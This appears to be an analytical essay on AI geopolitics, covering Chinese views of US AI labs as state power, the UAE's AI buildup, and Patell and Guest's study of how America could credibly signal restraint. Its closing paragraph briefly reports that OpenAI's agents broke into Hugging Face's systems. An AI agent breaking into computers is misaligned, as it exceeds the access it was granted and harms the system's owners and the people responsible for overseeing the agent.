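Chinese observers don't always separate American companies from the American government. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Xiao of Chinese military researchers' writing on AlphaGo, the program that played the board game Go better than any human. The researchers consistently treated the abilities of its developer, Google's London-based laboratory DeepMind, as an extension of American state power.

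This may be a case of mirror-imaging, because Chinese officials are used to a state that is involved in most things. Harvard's D3 reports that state-linked bodies accounted for nearly a quarter of the 1,177 generative AI services registered in China by early 2026. But a Chinese analyst could also find plenty of support for this view in America. The Pentagon has given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The ban on releasing Mythos to foreigners and the White House accord would also look like state control, though Anthropic's willingness to lose the Pentagon's business is evidence against it.

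Xiao's evidence comes from military researchers, whose job is to look for threats, and Chinese political leaders may disagree with them. If the leaders share the researchers' view, American companies' safety promises will not reassure them much. They may also take an executive's boast about reaching superintelligence first as a statement of national policy. American officials make a similar assumption when they treat DeepSeek's plans as the Chinese government's.

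### A newer entrant

The United Arab Emirates appointed a minister for AI in 2017 and wants to be among the world's leaders in the field by 2031. It has money, energy and some respectable models of its own, but it depends on imported chips. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, which had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. In 2025 the Emirati and American governments announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that is planned to draw five gigawatts eventually, with OpenAI among its first users.

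The Emirates gave up a partner when they chose American suppliers over Chinese ones, which made the choice a stronger signal of alignment with the United States. But they had little choice if they wanted the best chips, so it is weak evidence of what they would do with a supply of their own. Even their present plans depend on decisions in Washington. On 20 November Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, but he didn't say whether this would affect projects that had already begun.

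### Why present restraint may not last

Liam Patell and Oliver Guest, of the research groups GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, consider how the United States could reassure others if it were the first to get powerful AI, meaning systems that outperform people at most or all intellectual tasks. Some strategists think such systems could give one country a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way in every field indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that this is possible. But if China or Russia believed it was, and feared that the United States would use the advantage to destroy them as states, which Patell and Guest call trampling, they might attack first. The United States debated a similar attack on China's nuclear plants in 1964, but in this case it would be the target.

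The first difficulty is the power-shift problem. America's present restraint, like the cooperation of Yoder's rising state, may last only while others can punish America for abandoning it. Penalties may also deter less as the American economy grows. If Washington deposited $600 billion abroad as a guarantee of good behaviour, the deposit would equal about 2 per cent of yearly output now, but only 0.2 per cent if AI made the economy ten times larger.

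The type-shift problem is close to Rosato's point that a state's intentions may change. Patell and Guest add that adversaries may expect American leaders to become more aggressive at the prospect of overwhelming power.

Together, these problems undermine some signals that work well in ordinary crises. Sunk costs can identify a determined state, as in Fearon's model, but here they can't identify a restrained one. Suppose that avoiding a preventive war and getting powerful AI is worth 10 to a restrained state, and 40 to an aggressive one that plans to trample its rivals afterwards. The aggressive state will match any payment the restrained one is willing to make, so spending money at the outset doesn't distinguish them. A penalty only for trampling others can work, but in this example it would have to exceed 30, the extra gain from trampling.

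Patell and Guest go through the measures that might help.

| Measure | How it might reassure others | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regular diplomacy | Repeated contact could reveal a change in aims | Mostly cheap talk |
| Writing respect for sovereignty into the rules for how AI models behave | Models would refuse to help with an attack | Developers can't yet make models follow rules reliably, and owners can undo the training |
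| Limits built into chips | AI systems would lack the most threatening abilities | Years from ready, and ordinary research could still produce new weapons |
| More oversight by Congress of secret weapons, covert action and first strikes | A president would find it harder to act alone | Voters may not punish an attack that succeeds |
| Valuable assets held abroad | America would lose them if it attacked | The sum may be too small, and a powerful state might take them back |
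| Weapons that can fire only in response to an attack | A first strike would be impossible | Speculative technology |

The assets held abroad could be AI chips, which American companies would use remotely but the host country could seize or destroy. Using chips avoids the question of when to return the deposit, because America would benefit from them throughout. Trump's statement about data centres conflicts with this arrangement, since keeping every American chip at home would leave other countries with no American chips to hold.

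Some of the other measures could backfire. If the Pentagon suddenly announced strict rules for weapons designed by AI, other governments might conclude that it was about to have such weapons. A promise that a system lacks a certain capability is also very hard to check, because America would have to prove that it had no secret system with that capability.

Patell and Guest acknowledge that nothing on the list would satisfy an adversary who was sure that America would soon be supreme and meant it harm. Their case is stronger for an adversary who is unsure. Chinese leaders might, for example, see a 40 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that America would then get it first, and a 50 per cent chance that it would use it to destroy China's government. The combined risk is 10 per cent. If American measures halved the last of these probabilities, the risk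 would fall to 5 per cent, which might be low enough to make war with a nuclear power look much worse than waiting. If Chinese leaders also expected to catch up, the reassurance would only have to last a few years.

The historical evidence for them is mixed. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not use its bombs to destroy the Soviet Union. But it had only about fifty bombs as late as 1948, and its public was tired of war, so the shift in power was smaller than it looked. China has kept its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, but it has stopped holding down the size of its arsenal.

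### How this differs from 1964

American analysts in 1963 misjudged China's factories, but they could see the main constraint on its behaviour, the huge American advantage in nuclear weapons. AI developers and their governments face no constraint as strong. Analysts can use satellite images to find a data centre and estimate how much power it draws, but not to learn what its chips are computing, and a company can rent chips on another continent. An unreleased model leaves even fewer traces than the enrichment plant at Lanzhou did.

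The constraints also change faster. China needed 17 years from its first nuclear test to deploy a missile that could reach the American mainland, so a forecast based on its weakness could stay useful for years. If Asia Society is right, China closed most of the gap in AI models while American officials were still tightening the controls meant to preserve it. In November 2026 alone, Washington restricted the renting of chips abroad and Nvidia stopped shipments that the government had licensed earlier. A judgement about China that relies on its shortage of chips needs checking every few months.

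When China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964, it was clear that Mao and a handful of colleagues controlled it, and the difficulty was judging their intentions. In American AI, company executives decide what to build and when to pause, while the government can block a sale or buy the result. Chinese executives have similar freedom until the party decides to intervene. An observer therefore has to judge the intentions of several actors and also which of them will be in charge when a system becomes seriously dangerous.

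This may cause trouble sooner than any decisive advantage would. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, officials in Washington might learn of it from Beijing. They would then have to convince people who see American laboratories as part of the American state that the government had not ordered the break-in.
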